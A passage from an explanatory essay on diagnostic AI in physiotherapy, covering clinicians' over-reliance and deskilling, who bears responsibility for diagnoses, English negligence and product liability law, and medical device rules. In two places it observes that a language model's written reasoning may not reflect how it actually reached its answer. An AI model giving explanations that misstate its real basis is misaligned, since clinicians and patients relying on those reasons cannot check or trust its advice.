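Clinicians may also differ in how they react to a label such as "doubt". Brun and colleagues gave their 127 physiotherapists a 12-item questionnaire on how badly they tolerate uncertainty, and counted how often they asked for scans and other test results. In the easy case, those who tolerated uncertainty badly and asked for more results chose less suitable treatment. The researchers found no such effect in the two harder cases. The study didn't involve AI, so it can't show how physiotherapists respond to AI advice, but it suggests testing whether a "doubt"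 label on a simple case leads some of them to order scans that the patient doesn't need.

### Training and warnings

The 16 therapists in the 2024 experiment also tried training meant to teach them where the AI was reliable. Before using the AI, they could look up patients similar to the one they were about to assess and see how well the AI had scored those patients and how much human therapists had agreed.

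Lee and colleagues conclude that the examples improved the therapists' reliance on AI, but the evidence is thin. The therapists made the right decision 89.6% of the time with the examples and 88.9% without, a difference of about one decision in 128. Wrong advice lowered their F1 score by 7 points with the examples and 11 without. However, they had scored higher with the examples before seeing any AI output (86 compared with 81), so the two sets of cases may not have been equally hard. Each assessment took them 45 seconds with the examples and 60 without.

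Warning clinicians about AI errors may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians and looked for an invented disease in pictures of tissue samples. Students who received information about the AI's error rate took on less of its bias than those who received none. The students could check the advice at a glance because they only had to judge which of two colours was more common, whereas a physiotherapist who doubts a program's diagnosis usually has to examine the patient again.

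Feedback on real cases would probably teach clinicians more. A clinic could record the clinician's initial diagnosis, the program's output, the final decision and the diagnosis that later proved correct. After some months, each physiotherapist could see how often she had been right to override the program.

### Loss of skill

A clinician can correct a program's errors only if she can still make the diagnosis herself. Optometrists interviewed for *Optometrists' Perspectives Regarding Artificial Intelligence Aids* welcomed AI support but raised gaining and keeping diagnostic skill, among other issues.

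The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken clinicians' own skills comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without the software, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Searching a video for growths is also quite unlike feeling how far a shin slides forward in a knee test. The closest parallel among the allied health professions is probably a radiographer or optometrist who reads images all day with the software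 switched on.

AI can also distort what clinicians learn from their own patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a system wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave these patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them, regardless of their general attitude toward AI. A physiotherapist could make the same mistake if a program wrongly predicted which patients with back pain would respond to an exercise. She would prescribe the exercise to those patients more often, see many of them recover, as people with back pain usually do, and conclude that the prediction was correct.

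Students and new staff may never acquire the skill in the first place. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, students said the AI's diagnosis changed their mind in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. A student who sees the AI's answer before every attempt gets little practice at diagnosing. Departments could have everyone, including students, assess some cases each month with the software off and compare the results with earlier months. This would give students practice and show whether other staff were losing their skill.

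## Should the clinician keep responsibility for the diagnosis?

People who want the physiotherapist to stay responsible for the diagnosis may mean that she should make it, that she should check the one the software makes, or that she should answer for it if it proves wrong. Different people can hold these duties. A student may diagnose a footballer's torn ligament, a supervisor may check by repeating the Lachman test, and the clinic may have to answer to the footballer if both were wrong. An argument for one duty may therefore fail to support the others. For example, an argument that a person should examine every knee doesn't establish that she should take the blame for a program's error, and the need for someone to blame doesn't establish that this person would diagnose better than the program.

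John Cowman, chief executive of the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy, responds to media coverage of an "AI physiotherapist" for back pain in *Why AI cannot ever entirely replace a real physiotherapist*. He argues that a look, a throwaway remark or something a relative does can reveal what is wrong with a patient, and that AI should remain a tool for clinicians. By contrast, *How to replace a physiotherapist* (2021) argues that AI will probably automate tasks that physiotherapists consider core to their discipline. Its examples include video analysis, language processing and prediction algorithms.

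Cowman denies only that AI can replace a physiotherapist entirely, so the two positions are less opposed than their titles suggest. Software may take over some of the tasks involved in making a diagnosis. Responsibility for the diagnosis is different, because a professional regulator could not discipline a program, however accurate it became.

### The case for more autonomous tools

Before the Flok pilot, people in Cambridgeshire waited an average of 18 weeks for musculoskeletal care. Suppose ten people on such a waiting list have a spinal infection or cancer. An app that recognises six of them on the day they join can send them for tests months before a physiotherapist would have seen them. The other four are no worse off if they keep their places in the queue, unless the app's reassurance stops them from seeking help sooner. But if the app takes them off the list and treats them itself,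 they lose the appointment at which a physiotherapist might have noticed the disease. Long waits are therefore a good reason to let software speed up a patient's care, but a weaker reason to let it remove the patient from human care.

Software could also free up physiotherapists' time. In *How should AI be used in physiotherapy?*, Pete Haynes, an Australian physiotherapist who builds digital tools for the profession, points out that this makes access fairer only if services spend the time on people who would otherwise miss out.

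Physiotherapists' limited accuracy is another reason to consider autonomous tools. In the vignette surveys, they did much worse on serious cases than on musculoskeletal ones, and patients rarely know how good their physiotherapist is at recognising serious disease.

Recent evidence from general medicine includes Microsoft's test of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which *Science* published on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO makes a language model play a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which one simulated doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests to tell them apart, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would add little, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then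 asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model with access to the full case file supplies each finding only when the panel asks for it.

The *Science* study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department visits that ended in hospital admission. The table takes its main results from *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) and its results for other models from Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

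| | Difficult published cases | Emergency admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors without reference materials | 22% | – |
| Generalist doctors with reference materials | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | almost the same as with MAI-DxO |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.5 with MAI-DxO | almost 87% | about 85% |

Microsoft's claim of "up to four times" the doctors' accuracy compares the system with doctors who scored 22% and could not look anything up. Most of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying language model. With GPT-5, the panel added about four percentage points of accuracy on the published cases and cut the estimated cost of each diagnosis by about $3,000, from $8,400. On these cases, GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5 when each worked alone, so a clinic can't assume that a newer model will diagnose better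 with the same short prompt.

Even so, a gap of 47 percentage points between the system and the doctors is too large to dismiss, although the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that such cases usually go to specialists or teams. Sada El-Balad's *هل اقترب عصر الطبيب الآلي؟* adds that the cases were in writing, and that neither the doctors nor the AI could examine a patient or look at a scan.

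The study's most important limitation for a physiotherapy clinic is that it included almost nobody with a harmless problem. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in the published cases was healthy or had a benign condition, so they could not measure false positives. The emergency cases added for *Science* don't solve this, because the hospital had admitted all those patients.

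Based on the American military data, we might expect about 15 of every 1,000 people with back pain to have a serious disease. Suppose a program detects 12 of them. If it also flags 2% of the other 985 people, it raises about 20 false alarms, and 38% of its alarms are correct. If it instead flags 20% of those 985, it raises 197 false alarms, and only 6% of its alarms are correct. Microsoft's results are compatible with either program.

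The next study may narrow this down. NDTV's *Microsoft AI Beats Doctors In Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* reports that the researchers will test the system on patients in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, many of whom have nothing seriously wrong. According to UA.News, patients who consent will use the system alongside their usual care, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

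### Evidence from touch, observation and follow-up questions

Cowman's examples suggest an argument for having the clinician make the diagnosis. A diagnosis should take account of all the relevant evidence, and some of it comes only from touching, watching and questioning the patient. The physiotherapist has this evidence and the program doesn't, so she should make the diagnosis.

Sensors and better questioning are narrowing the gap, though. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model working alone focused on a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The simulated panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and the panel then ordered the right tests and reached the correct diagnosis at less than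 a quarter of the cost. The case resembles Cowman's example of the throwaway remark, except that here a program asked the question that prompted the patient's answer.

In that simulation, however, a language model played the patient, using a written case. A real patient might deny drinking the sanitiser, or be too confused to remember. Dominic King, the head of Microsoft's health team, made a related point about older tests of medical AI in a remark relayed by NDTV: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary".

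Physical tests are even harder to replace. A program can prompt for the result of a Lachman test, but somebody has to pull on the shin, and the accuracy of the result depends heavily on who does it.

This reply shows that a person should examine the knee, but not that the same person should decide what the findings mean. The physiotherapist could enter "positive Lachman test" and let the software combine it with the history. But some evidence is hard to enter, such as a wince, or a thigh so tense that the test result means little. She also chooses each test in response to the last one, often while her hands are still on the knee. The argument therefore gives her a good claim to diagnose an injured knee, but it gives much less support to someone who grades retinal photographs, because the software can analyse the same photographs.

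### The patient's goals and circumstances

A functional diagnosis depends on what the patient needs to do. The footballer's knee prevents her from turning at speed, which matters if she wants to play next season. Someone with the same injury who wants only to walk to work may have no important limitation once the swelling goes down. A scan can't show these goals, so the argument is that a clinician who has talked to the patient should make the diagnosis.

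But the patient knows her goals better than the clinician does. If knowing them gives someone authority, much of it belongs to her, so the argument supports a shared decision more than the clinician's sole judgement. It also applies mainly to the functional diagnosis, because whether the ligament is torn doesn't depend on whether the footballer wants to play again.

A defender of the clinician's role can reply that patients often need help working out what they want. The footballer may not know that some people return to sport without surgery, or how much exercise that would take. Haynes includes this help in his account of patient autonomy, which he describes as understanding the options, weighing the trade-offs and applying them to one's own life. He thinks AI could help patients prepare questions for an appointment, but could also steer them towards what is common instead of what suits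 them. Clinicians can do this too, so the risk is a reason to involve the patient whether the advice comes from AI or a clinician.

A patient's goals can also affect how much certainty about the disease is worth pursuing. If the footballer would refuse an operation whatever the MRI scan showed, the scan is less useful to her.

The usual design of AI tools leaves little room for this conversation. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, give the example of software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can accept or override the recommendation, so the patient's wishes affect the treatment only through the clinician's choice. Lawton and colleagues suggest that software could instead predict the result of each treatment, or highlight the most relevant data, and leave the decision to the clinician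 and the patient. For the footballer, a program could estimate how likely her knee is to give way again with exercises alone and with surgery, and she and her physiotherapist would then choose together.

### Catching the software's errors

The argument for having a clinician check the software's diagnosis is that all diagnostic software makes mistakes, and that she will correct some of them without overturning too many correct answers. Whether this is true depends on the clinician, the software and the evidence available to each.

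People often fail to catch the software's errors, as the experiments with optometrists and radiographers showed. Improving on the software also gets harder as it becomes more accurate. If a program is right 90% of the time, a clinician has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to improve on it, and more than 49 times as likely if the program is right 98% of the time.

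She may also lack the information she needs to check a program's advice. Lawton and colleagues point out that the advice may make a clinician doubt her own assessment when she doesn't know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Haynes worries that note-taking tools that suggest what a clinician has left out, or which treatment to consider, may over time change what she notices and records. Her check would then start from evidence that software had helped to select. *Generative Conversations in Physiotherapy*, a guide for the profession, also warns that dependence on AI could weaken the hands-on skills physiotherapists would use to check it.

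These objections rest on experiments in which clinicians mostly looked at the same images or videos as the software, but a physiotherapist who examines the knee has separate evidence. Suppose an MRI program misses 6 of 100 torn ligaments, in line with the pooled sensitivity of 94%. A Lachman test that detects 81% of tears would find about 5 of those 6, if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. The Lachman test would also be positive in about 15% of people with an intact ligament, so the physiotherapist could not simply overrule the program whenever her result differed.

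So the argument supports a check when the clinician brings new evidence, but it gives little support to having someone glance at the same picture and press "accept". It also doesn't show that the check must come from a clinician. In the London retinal study, adding a simple eyesight test raised the lowest sensitivity without anyone reviewing the software's answers.

### Giving reasons and taking the blame

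If a physiotherapist tells a footballer that her ligament is intact and it later proves to be torn, she can ask the physiotherapist why, and she can complain to the clinic or the physiotherapist's regulator. A program can't answer for a mistake in this way. It can generate an explanation, but Knauer and colleagues warn that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. So a person has to be accountable and, on this argument, it should be the clinician who made the final decision.

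A clinician who keeps responsibility for the diagnosis may still be unable to explain it well. According to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, patients expect doctors to explain how medical AI works, but with some systems this may not be possible. A physiotherapist can explain what she felt in the knee and why it worried her, but she can't explain an AI score that she accepted without knowing what produced it.

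The more serious objection is that the clinician may take the blame for something she could not control. Lawton and colleagues cite a 2019 article by M. C. Elish on what she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator of a partly automated system may absorb the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

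Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. They compare her to the driver of a partly self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact. The driver had agreed to take over when necessary but had no time to react. Similarly, a physiotherapist may be formally allowed to reject a program's advice but have only a few minutes to decide and no information about the program's error rate. Clinicians involved in serious errors can also develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and Lawton and colleagues expect this to be worse when nobody can explain the AI's mistake well enough to learn from it.

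*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that this matters no less when the clinician's employer pays the compensation, for two reasons. A lawsuit can still harm the clinician personally and professionally, and developers who escape liability have little reason to make their software safer than profit requires.

Accountability requires people to answer for a diagnosis, but it doesn't require the clinician to answer for every part of it. It would be fairer for each party to answer for what it controls. The physiotherapist controls how carefully she examines the patient and what she writes down. The developer controls the training data and the testing, and the clinic decides which program to buy and how long each appointment lasts.

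*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests a simpler rule, in which the developer would answer for an autonomous tool that staff use correctly and the clinician would answer when a tool only assists her. This works when the two roles are clearly separate, but busy staff can turn an assistive tool into an autonomous one by accepting everything it suggests. A developer could also avoid responsibility by calling its product "decision support". Lawton and colleagues note that developers already have a reason to do so, because it makes approval cheaper and quicker.

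### When the AI advises urgent referral and the examination is normal

Suppose a 62-year-old man has had back pain for six weeks. A program that analyses his notes advises an urgent referral for a possible spinal tumour. The physiotherapist finds normal strength, reflexes and sensation, and tapping on his spine doesn't hurt. She has to decide whether to follow the advice.

The clinician's examination provides evidence that the program didn't have, but the value of a normal result depends on how often a tumour produces an abnormal one. A tumour inside a vertebra may not yet press on any nerve, so the examination can be normal. Suppose that, after the program's alarm, the probability of a tumour is 10%, and that the examination is abnormal in half of people with a tumour and a fifth of those without. The likelihood ratio for a normal examination is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.63, which lowers the probability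 only to about 6.5%. If the examination were abnormal in 95% of people with a tumour, a normal result would lower the probability to 0.7%.

Whether 6.5% is high enough to justify a referral depends on how bad each mistake would be. Referral is the better choice when:

probability of disease > harm of a needless referral / (harm of a needless referral + harm of a missed disease)

If missing a tumour is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is 1 / 51, or about 2%. The physiotherapist should then refer the patient if his probability of having a tumour is 6.5%, but not if it is 0.7%. The figure of 50 is a value judgement, and the patient should have a say in it. He can tell her whether he would rather accept a small risk than spend days having hospital tests.

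Before deciding, the clinician should find out why the program flagged the patient. If it was because his notes mention cancer, and he explains that it was his brother who had it, there is much less reason for concern. If it was because of his own history of cancer and recent weight loss, those are still reasons for concern even though his examination was normal.

The risk of overruling a program also depends on whether the physiotherapist is adding a safeguard, by referring a patient the program did not flag, or removing one, by dismissing an alarm. The emergency staff who sent the Flok patient home overruled an alarm that proved correct. A clinic could therefore let any physiotherapist raise the urgency on her own judgement, but require a specific reason or a colleague's opinion before she lowers it. This would be practical only if the program raised few false alarms. Otherwise, too many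 healthy people would be sent to hospital, or colleagues would start to approve every request without much thought.

Fear of blame also pushes clinicians towards referral. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians worried about lawsuits if they failed to act on a program's warning or acted too slowly. Psychiatrists and other doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had similar concerns about cases where their own assessment differed from the AI's advice. If the physiotherapist alone answers for a missed tumour, and nobody answers for needless referrals, the safest choice for her is to refer every patient the AI flags, whatever her own examination shows.

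A clinic can reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance what it expects from her when she disagrees with an alarm. It might ask her to examine the patient properly, record her reasons and see him again within a week. The developer and the clinic would answer for how often the program raises false alarms or misses disease. She should still refer the man in this example if his cancer history is real, because her examination could not rule out a tumour.

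## Who answers for an error under professional rules and law

Now suppose the program makes the opposite mistake with the 62-year-old man. His notes show that he was treated for prostate cancer four years ago, but the program classes his back pain as nonspecific. The physiotherapist, who works for an NHS trust, finds nothing abnormal, accepts the result and gives him exercises. Three months later, his legs become weak. A scan shows that the cancer has spread to his spine and is pressing on the spinal cord, and even after an operation he can't walk without help.

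The physiotherapist, the trust and the company that developed the program may all have to answer for the error, in different ways. The physiotherapist's regulator can discipline her. The patient can sue for negligence, claiming that someone failed to take reasonable care. He may also be able to sue the company under product liability law, where he would have to show that the program was defective but not that anyone was careless.

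| | Professional discipline | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may answer | The physiotherapist | The physiotherapist, the trust or the developer | Usually the developer |
| What has to be shown | She is not currently fit to practise without restriction | Someone with a duty to the patient fell below a reasonable standard and caused harm | The product was defective and caused harm |
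| Possible result | A caution, conditions on her work, suspension or removal from the register | Compensation | Compensation |

A disciplinary panel might decide that a good physiotherapist made one mistake and has learned from it, while the trust still pays compensation. A physiotherapist who accepted every AI result for a year without examining anyone could lose her registration even if none of her patients came to harm.

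### What professional bodies expect

In the United Kingdom, the Health and Care Professions Council regulates physiotherapists, radiographers, speech and language therapists, occupational therapists and podiatrists. One of its panels would want to know whether the physiotherapist read the man's notes, asked about his cancer, examined him properly and recorded why she agreed with the program. The program's mistake would not excuse her for omitting any of these steps.

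Professional associations have also published positions on AI. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *Use of artificial intelligence in physiotherapy* (2026), issued in August, is one of the firmest. It bars AI from replacing professional judgement, clinical reasoning, diagnosis or advice, and requires oversight by a registered physiotherapist, who "retains professional responsibility for the care provided". Read strictly, this would exclude a clinic where an app assesses and accepts patients no physiotherapist has reviewed. But the association also wants the people responsible for each phase of an AI system's life to be identifiable and accountable, so it doesn't expect the physiotherapist to answer for everything.

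The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *AI in healthcare* explains that Australia's health practitioner regulator, Ahpra, and its National Boards apply existing duties, including those in a shared code of conduct, to the use of AI. If the association's guidance conflicts with Ahpra's, the association defers to Ahpra. A physiotherapist should use her own judgement about a tool even if Australia's device regulator has approved it. She can't measure a program's sensitivity herself, so this probably means checking what the tool is approved for, reading the published tests and noticing when its results don't match her patients.

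Two principles in the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) principles in action* make British physiotherapists accountable for AI-supported decisions. The society also wants a clear route to human review and explanation. In a passage about insurance, however, it describes liability for alleged malpractice involving AI as "not fully established". These positions are compatible because a physiotherapist can be accountable to the profession for a decision without being the person who must pay compensation for any harm it causes.

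The society lists app developers, clinicians, manufacturers and patients as parties who may be liable. A clinician might be liable for putting an unsuitable patient on an app, and a manufacturer for an app that works without human involvement and can't spot red flags. A patient might be responsible for not using an app as instructed, but courts should be slow to hold the patient responsible when the instructions or questions are unclear. Even orthopaedic surgeons got very different advice on urgency when they entered the same 30 written cases into a symptom checker.

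World Physiotherapy, which represents 129 national organisations, developed eight "Taipei principles" after a summit in October 2026. According to its *Responsible use of AI in physiotherapy*, the principles cover topics including equity and accessibility, transparency, professional capability, accountability and governance. They don't require or encourage anyone to adopt AI, and members may adapt them to local law.

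Portugal's professional order for physiotherapists, the Ordem dos Fisioterapeutas, has addressed outsourcing more directly. In July 2026 it approved an opinion calling for identifiable professional oversight and clear accountability in any model of care that uses AI. According to its *The Order approves a report on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), this covers contracted services as well as in-house ones. A clinic that buys in automated assessment therefore needs a named professional to oversee it.

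The World Health Organization and South Korea's health ministry announced the Seoul Declaration on AI in healthcare on 21 October 2026, but accounts differ on whether it makes clinicians legally responsible. 이 (2026), in *‘모두를 위한 AI 의료’시대를 열다…‘AI 헬스케어 서울선언문’ 발표*, reports that it assigns all final medical judgement, and the ethical and legal responsibility for it, to clinicians. 신 (2026), in *AI로 보건위기 조기 탐지…복지부·WHO, AI 헬스케어 서울선언문 채택*, describes a much weaker commitment to accountability and to oversight in proportion to a tool's purpose and risk. 신 also says the signatories agreed to respect each country's own laws. The declaration would therefore give a British court no reason to hold the physiotherapist liable, whichever account is right.

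The table shows which of these documents a physiotherapist has to follow.

| Document | Status | Position on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's shared code of conduct | Sets professional obligations for registered practitioners | The physiotherapist is responsible for safe, good-quality care |
| Australian Physiotherapy Association's statement | Advice, and Ahpra's guidance takes precedence | A registered physiotherapist retains professional responsibility |
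| Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's principles | Advice | The physiotherapist remains accountable for care decisions |
| Taipei principles | Advice | Accountability is one of the subjects covered |
| Portuguese order's opinion | Formal opinion of the professional order | Oversight must be identifiable and accountability clear |
| Seoul Declaration | International declaration that leaves national law in place | Accounts differ |

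### Whether the physiotherapist was negligent

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how existing law applies to unintended harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, which published it in July 2026. As Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, the statement is not legally binding, but it is a good guide to the arguments lawyers will use.

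In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an analysis for clinical cases, the law firm Clyde & Co expects courts to keep using the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. The test holds that a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of opinion in her profession supports what she did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis, so a physiotherapist can't defend a careless habit just by showing that many colleagues share it.

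In the man's case, each side would probably call an experienced physiotherapist as an expert witness on what a reasonable physiotherapist would have done with the same notes, patient and program. The notes mentioned his previous cancer, which is a red flag. If most competent physiotherapists would have asked about it and arranged tests, his physiotherapist was probably negligent, however good the program's record was. If the notes hadn't mentioned the cancer and the man had denied ever having it, the case against her would be much weaker, even though the program's output and the harm would be the same.

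The court would also consider any relevant regulatory guidelines. An expert might cite advice from the clinician's professional body as evidence of good practice, so that advice could influence the result even if it doesn't bind her.

A physiotherapist who doesn't understand a tool well enough is at greater risk of being held responsible for an error. If she didn't know that the program ignored free-text notes, for example, the man's lawyers could argue that she had no reasonable basis for relying on it. Failing to oversee its output properly could also count against her.

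The taskforce's lawyers also consider clinicians who don't use AI. They say a radiologist, for example, might face criticism for not using a system that is good at finding tumours, especially without a logical reason to avoid it. Most physiotherapists are far from this position. A diagnostic program would first have to be reliable and available, and so widely accepted in practice that no responsible body of physiotherapists could defend working without it. NICE's decision to let hospitals use four fracture programs while it waits for more evidence falls far short of that standard.

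Overriding a program raises the same legal question as following it. If the program had flagged the man's cancer and the physiotherapist had dismissed the warning, the court would ask whether a responsible body of physiotherapists would have done the same given her findings. A note such as "program flagged cancer; patient says it was his brother's; GP record confirms this" would help her much more than a bare "disagree".

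Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what prompt they gave it, how they applied its answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. The wording of the prompt can change the answer, as it did in the shoulder and elbow cases, so without the prompt an expert would struggle to judge whether the physiotherapist used the chatbot sensibly.

This account of liability is partly prediction. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI. Few cases have reached the courts in the area covered by the taskforce's statement, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). NHS guidance on AI products, quoted in Pulse, describes liability as "complex and largely uncharted".

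### Whether better care would have changed the outcome

Even if the physiotherapist was negligent, the man gets compensation only if he shows it is more than 50% likely that her negligence caused his injury. He would have to show that a careful physiotherapist would have referred him, and that treatment at that stage would have saved his ability to walk.

This rule can produce harsh results. In Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority (1987), a hospital missed a boy's hip fracture for five days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding a permanent disability. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for losing that chance, because the disability would probably have occurred anyway. The man with back pain could recover compensation for the whole injury if experts gave him a 70% chance of walking normally after prompt treatment, but he would usually recover nothing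 for the loss of his ability to walk if they put the chance at 40%.

AI makes it harder to establish what would have happened. If the complaint is that the physiotherapist should have used a program, someone has to show what its output would have been. Judging by ChatGPT's results in the Beijing study, a model would probably have missed the man's cancer if given a one-line description and caught it if given full notes. A court would also want evidence about his particular case, but the developer may have replaced the model by then, and even the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

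Suppose a GP had delayed the man's appointment before the physiotherapist missed the cancer, and nobody could tell how much of his disability each delay caused. In some cases where several causes combine to produce one injury, the courts accept that a claimant need only show that the negligence made a material contribution to the harm. Clyde & Co report that the taskforce's lawyers see no reason in principle why this approach could not apply to harm from AI.

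### What the employer has to answer for

The man would most likely sue the trust rather than the physiotherapist, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability). NHS Resolution's indemnity schemes then cover the claim. They still apply if she used AI outside the approved process, provided she was treating NHS patients as part of her job, but they don't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

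An NHS trust also has a non-delegable duty of care, which means that it remains responsible for a task being done carefully even when it gives the task to someone else. If the physiotherapist had good reason to rely on the program, but the developer had carelessly failed to test it on people with previous cancer, the trust could still be liable to the man. According to Mills & Reeve, another law firm, the taskforce added its discussion of non-delegable duties only after consulting on a draft. The final statement gives the example of an NHS trust that can't avoid liability for a diagnostic tool's defect by blaming the developer.

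The trust may then try to recover some of the money from the developer, under their contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. NHS Resolution advises NHS organisations to require that manufacturers hold enough indemnity cover, and to agree a clear route for recovering money. An organisation that accepts the risk in its contract may have to pay for the developer's mistake itself.

The trust also has to answer for its own decisions. It should choose a suitable tool, train the staff who use it and monitor whether its accuracy changes. NHS Resolution wants organisations to record which version of each tool they were using and when. Without those records, nobody may be able to establish whether the version that assessed the man in March was the one that passed the trust's checks in January.

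A self-employed physiotherapist has no employer to pay the claim, so her insurance matters more. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy treats the use of AI as part of physiotherapy practice for insurance purposes, but its policy does not specifically mention AI. Clyde & Co warn insurers about policies that neither clearly cover nor exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions. A physiotherapist with such a policy might discover the ambiguity only when a patient sues, so she should ask her insurer to confirm in writing that she is covered before she uses an AI diagnostic tool.

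### When the developer is liable

The man could sue the developer for negligence, for example because it tested the program badly or hid a known weakness. Negligence is easier to argue against a company that sells a back-pain program to physiotherapists than against the maker of a general chatbot. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the taskforce's lawyers conclude that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen when others used the model.

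The man would not have to prove carelessness in a product liability claim. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. But the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, and software on its own doesn't fit easily into either category. Clyde & Co think that an X-ray machine with built-in AI might qualify, but a chatbot would not. Patients harmed by the same software mistake could therefore have different rights, depending on whether the program was supplied inside a machine or over the internet.

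The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, intends to review whether the definition of a product should include software. Clyde & Co expect a public consultation later in 2026 but warn that any change may take some time. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive already expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

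The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors and other health professionals facing legal claims, argues that the British position is unfair to clinicians. The New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* summarises the society's concern that clinicians may bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system, particularly one that suggests diagnoses and treatment plans. The society has a financial interest in moving liability to developers, but it is right that a patient who can't use product liability law has more reason to sue the clinician or the clinician's employer.

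Treating software as a product would not help every injured patient. Suppose a program detects 80 of 100 spinal tumours, and a physical examination is abnormal in half of the 20 patients the program misses. Both would miss the other 10, even if the developer tested the program properly, the trust trained its staff and the physiotherapist did everything right. These patients would have no negligence claim, because nobody was negligent. A product liability claim might also fail if the developer had clearly stated that the program misses one tumour in five, because people may not be entitled to expect it to detect more. Some patients may therefore be seriously injured by a wrong diagnosis for which nobody is legally liable, as already happens when careful clinicians make mistakes without AI.

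NHS Resolution notes that harm caused by an AI device may go undetected for several years, and that current product liability law may not cover such cases. A claim under the 1987 Act generally expires ten years after the producer supplied the product, even if the patient has only just discovered the injury.

### When software counts as a medical device

Device law applies before liability law, since it determines what a developer has to prove before selling a program. In Britain, the EU and the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A program sold to detect fractures is a medical device, but a word processor is not, even if a physiotherapist uses it to write down a diagnosis.

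Whether a program that takes notes during appointments counts as a medical device depends on what else it does. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes recent guidance from the MHRA, the British device regulator. Under this guidance, products that only transcribe or summarise a conversation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. If the developer added a feature that suggested the likely cause of a patient's back pain, the program would probably become one. Device law usually doesn't cover a general chatbot because its maker does not sell it for diagnosis, even though a physiotherapist can easily use it that way.

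A device's class determines how much checking it needs. Manufacturers of most Class I software declare for themselves that their product meets the rules. HTN reports concern that many AI products are in this class, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in at least Class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Flok's back-pain software is in Class IIa.

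US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

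Fracture software fails the first condition because it analyses X-rays. A program that reads a physiotherapist's notes and lists possible diagnoses with its reasons might meet all four, but it would fail the third if it advised patients directly. The fourth condition is harder to apply to language models. A physiotherapist can check whether a model's stated reasons support its recommendation, but the recommendation may not actually be based on them.

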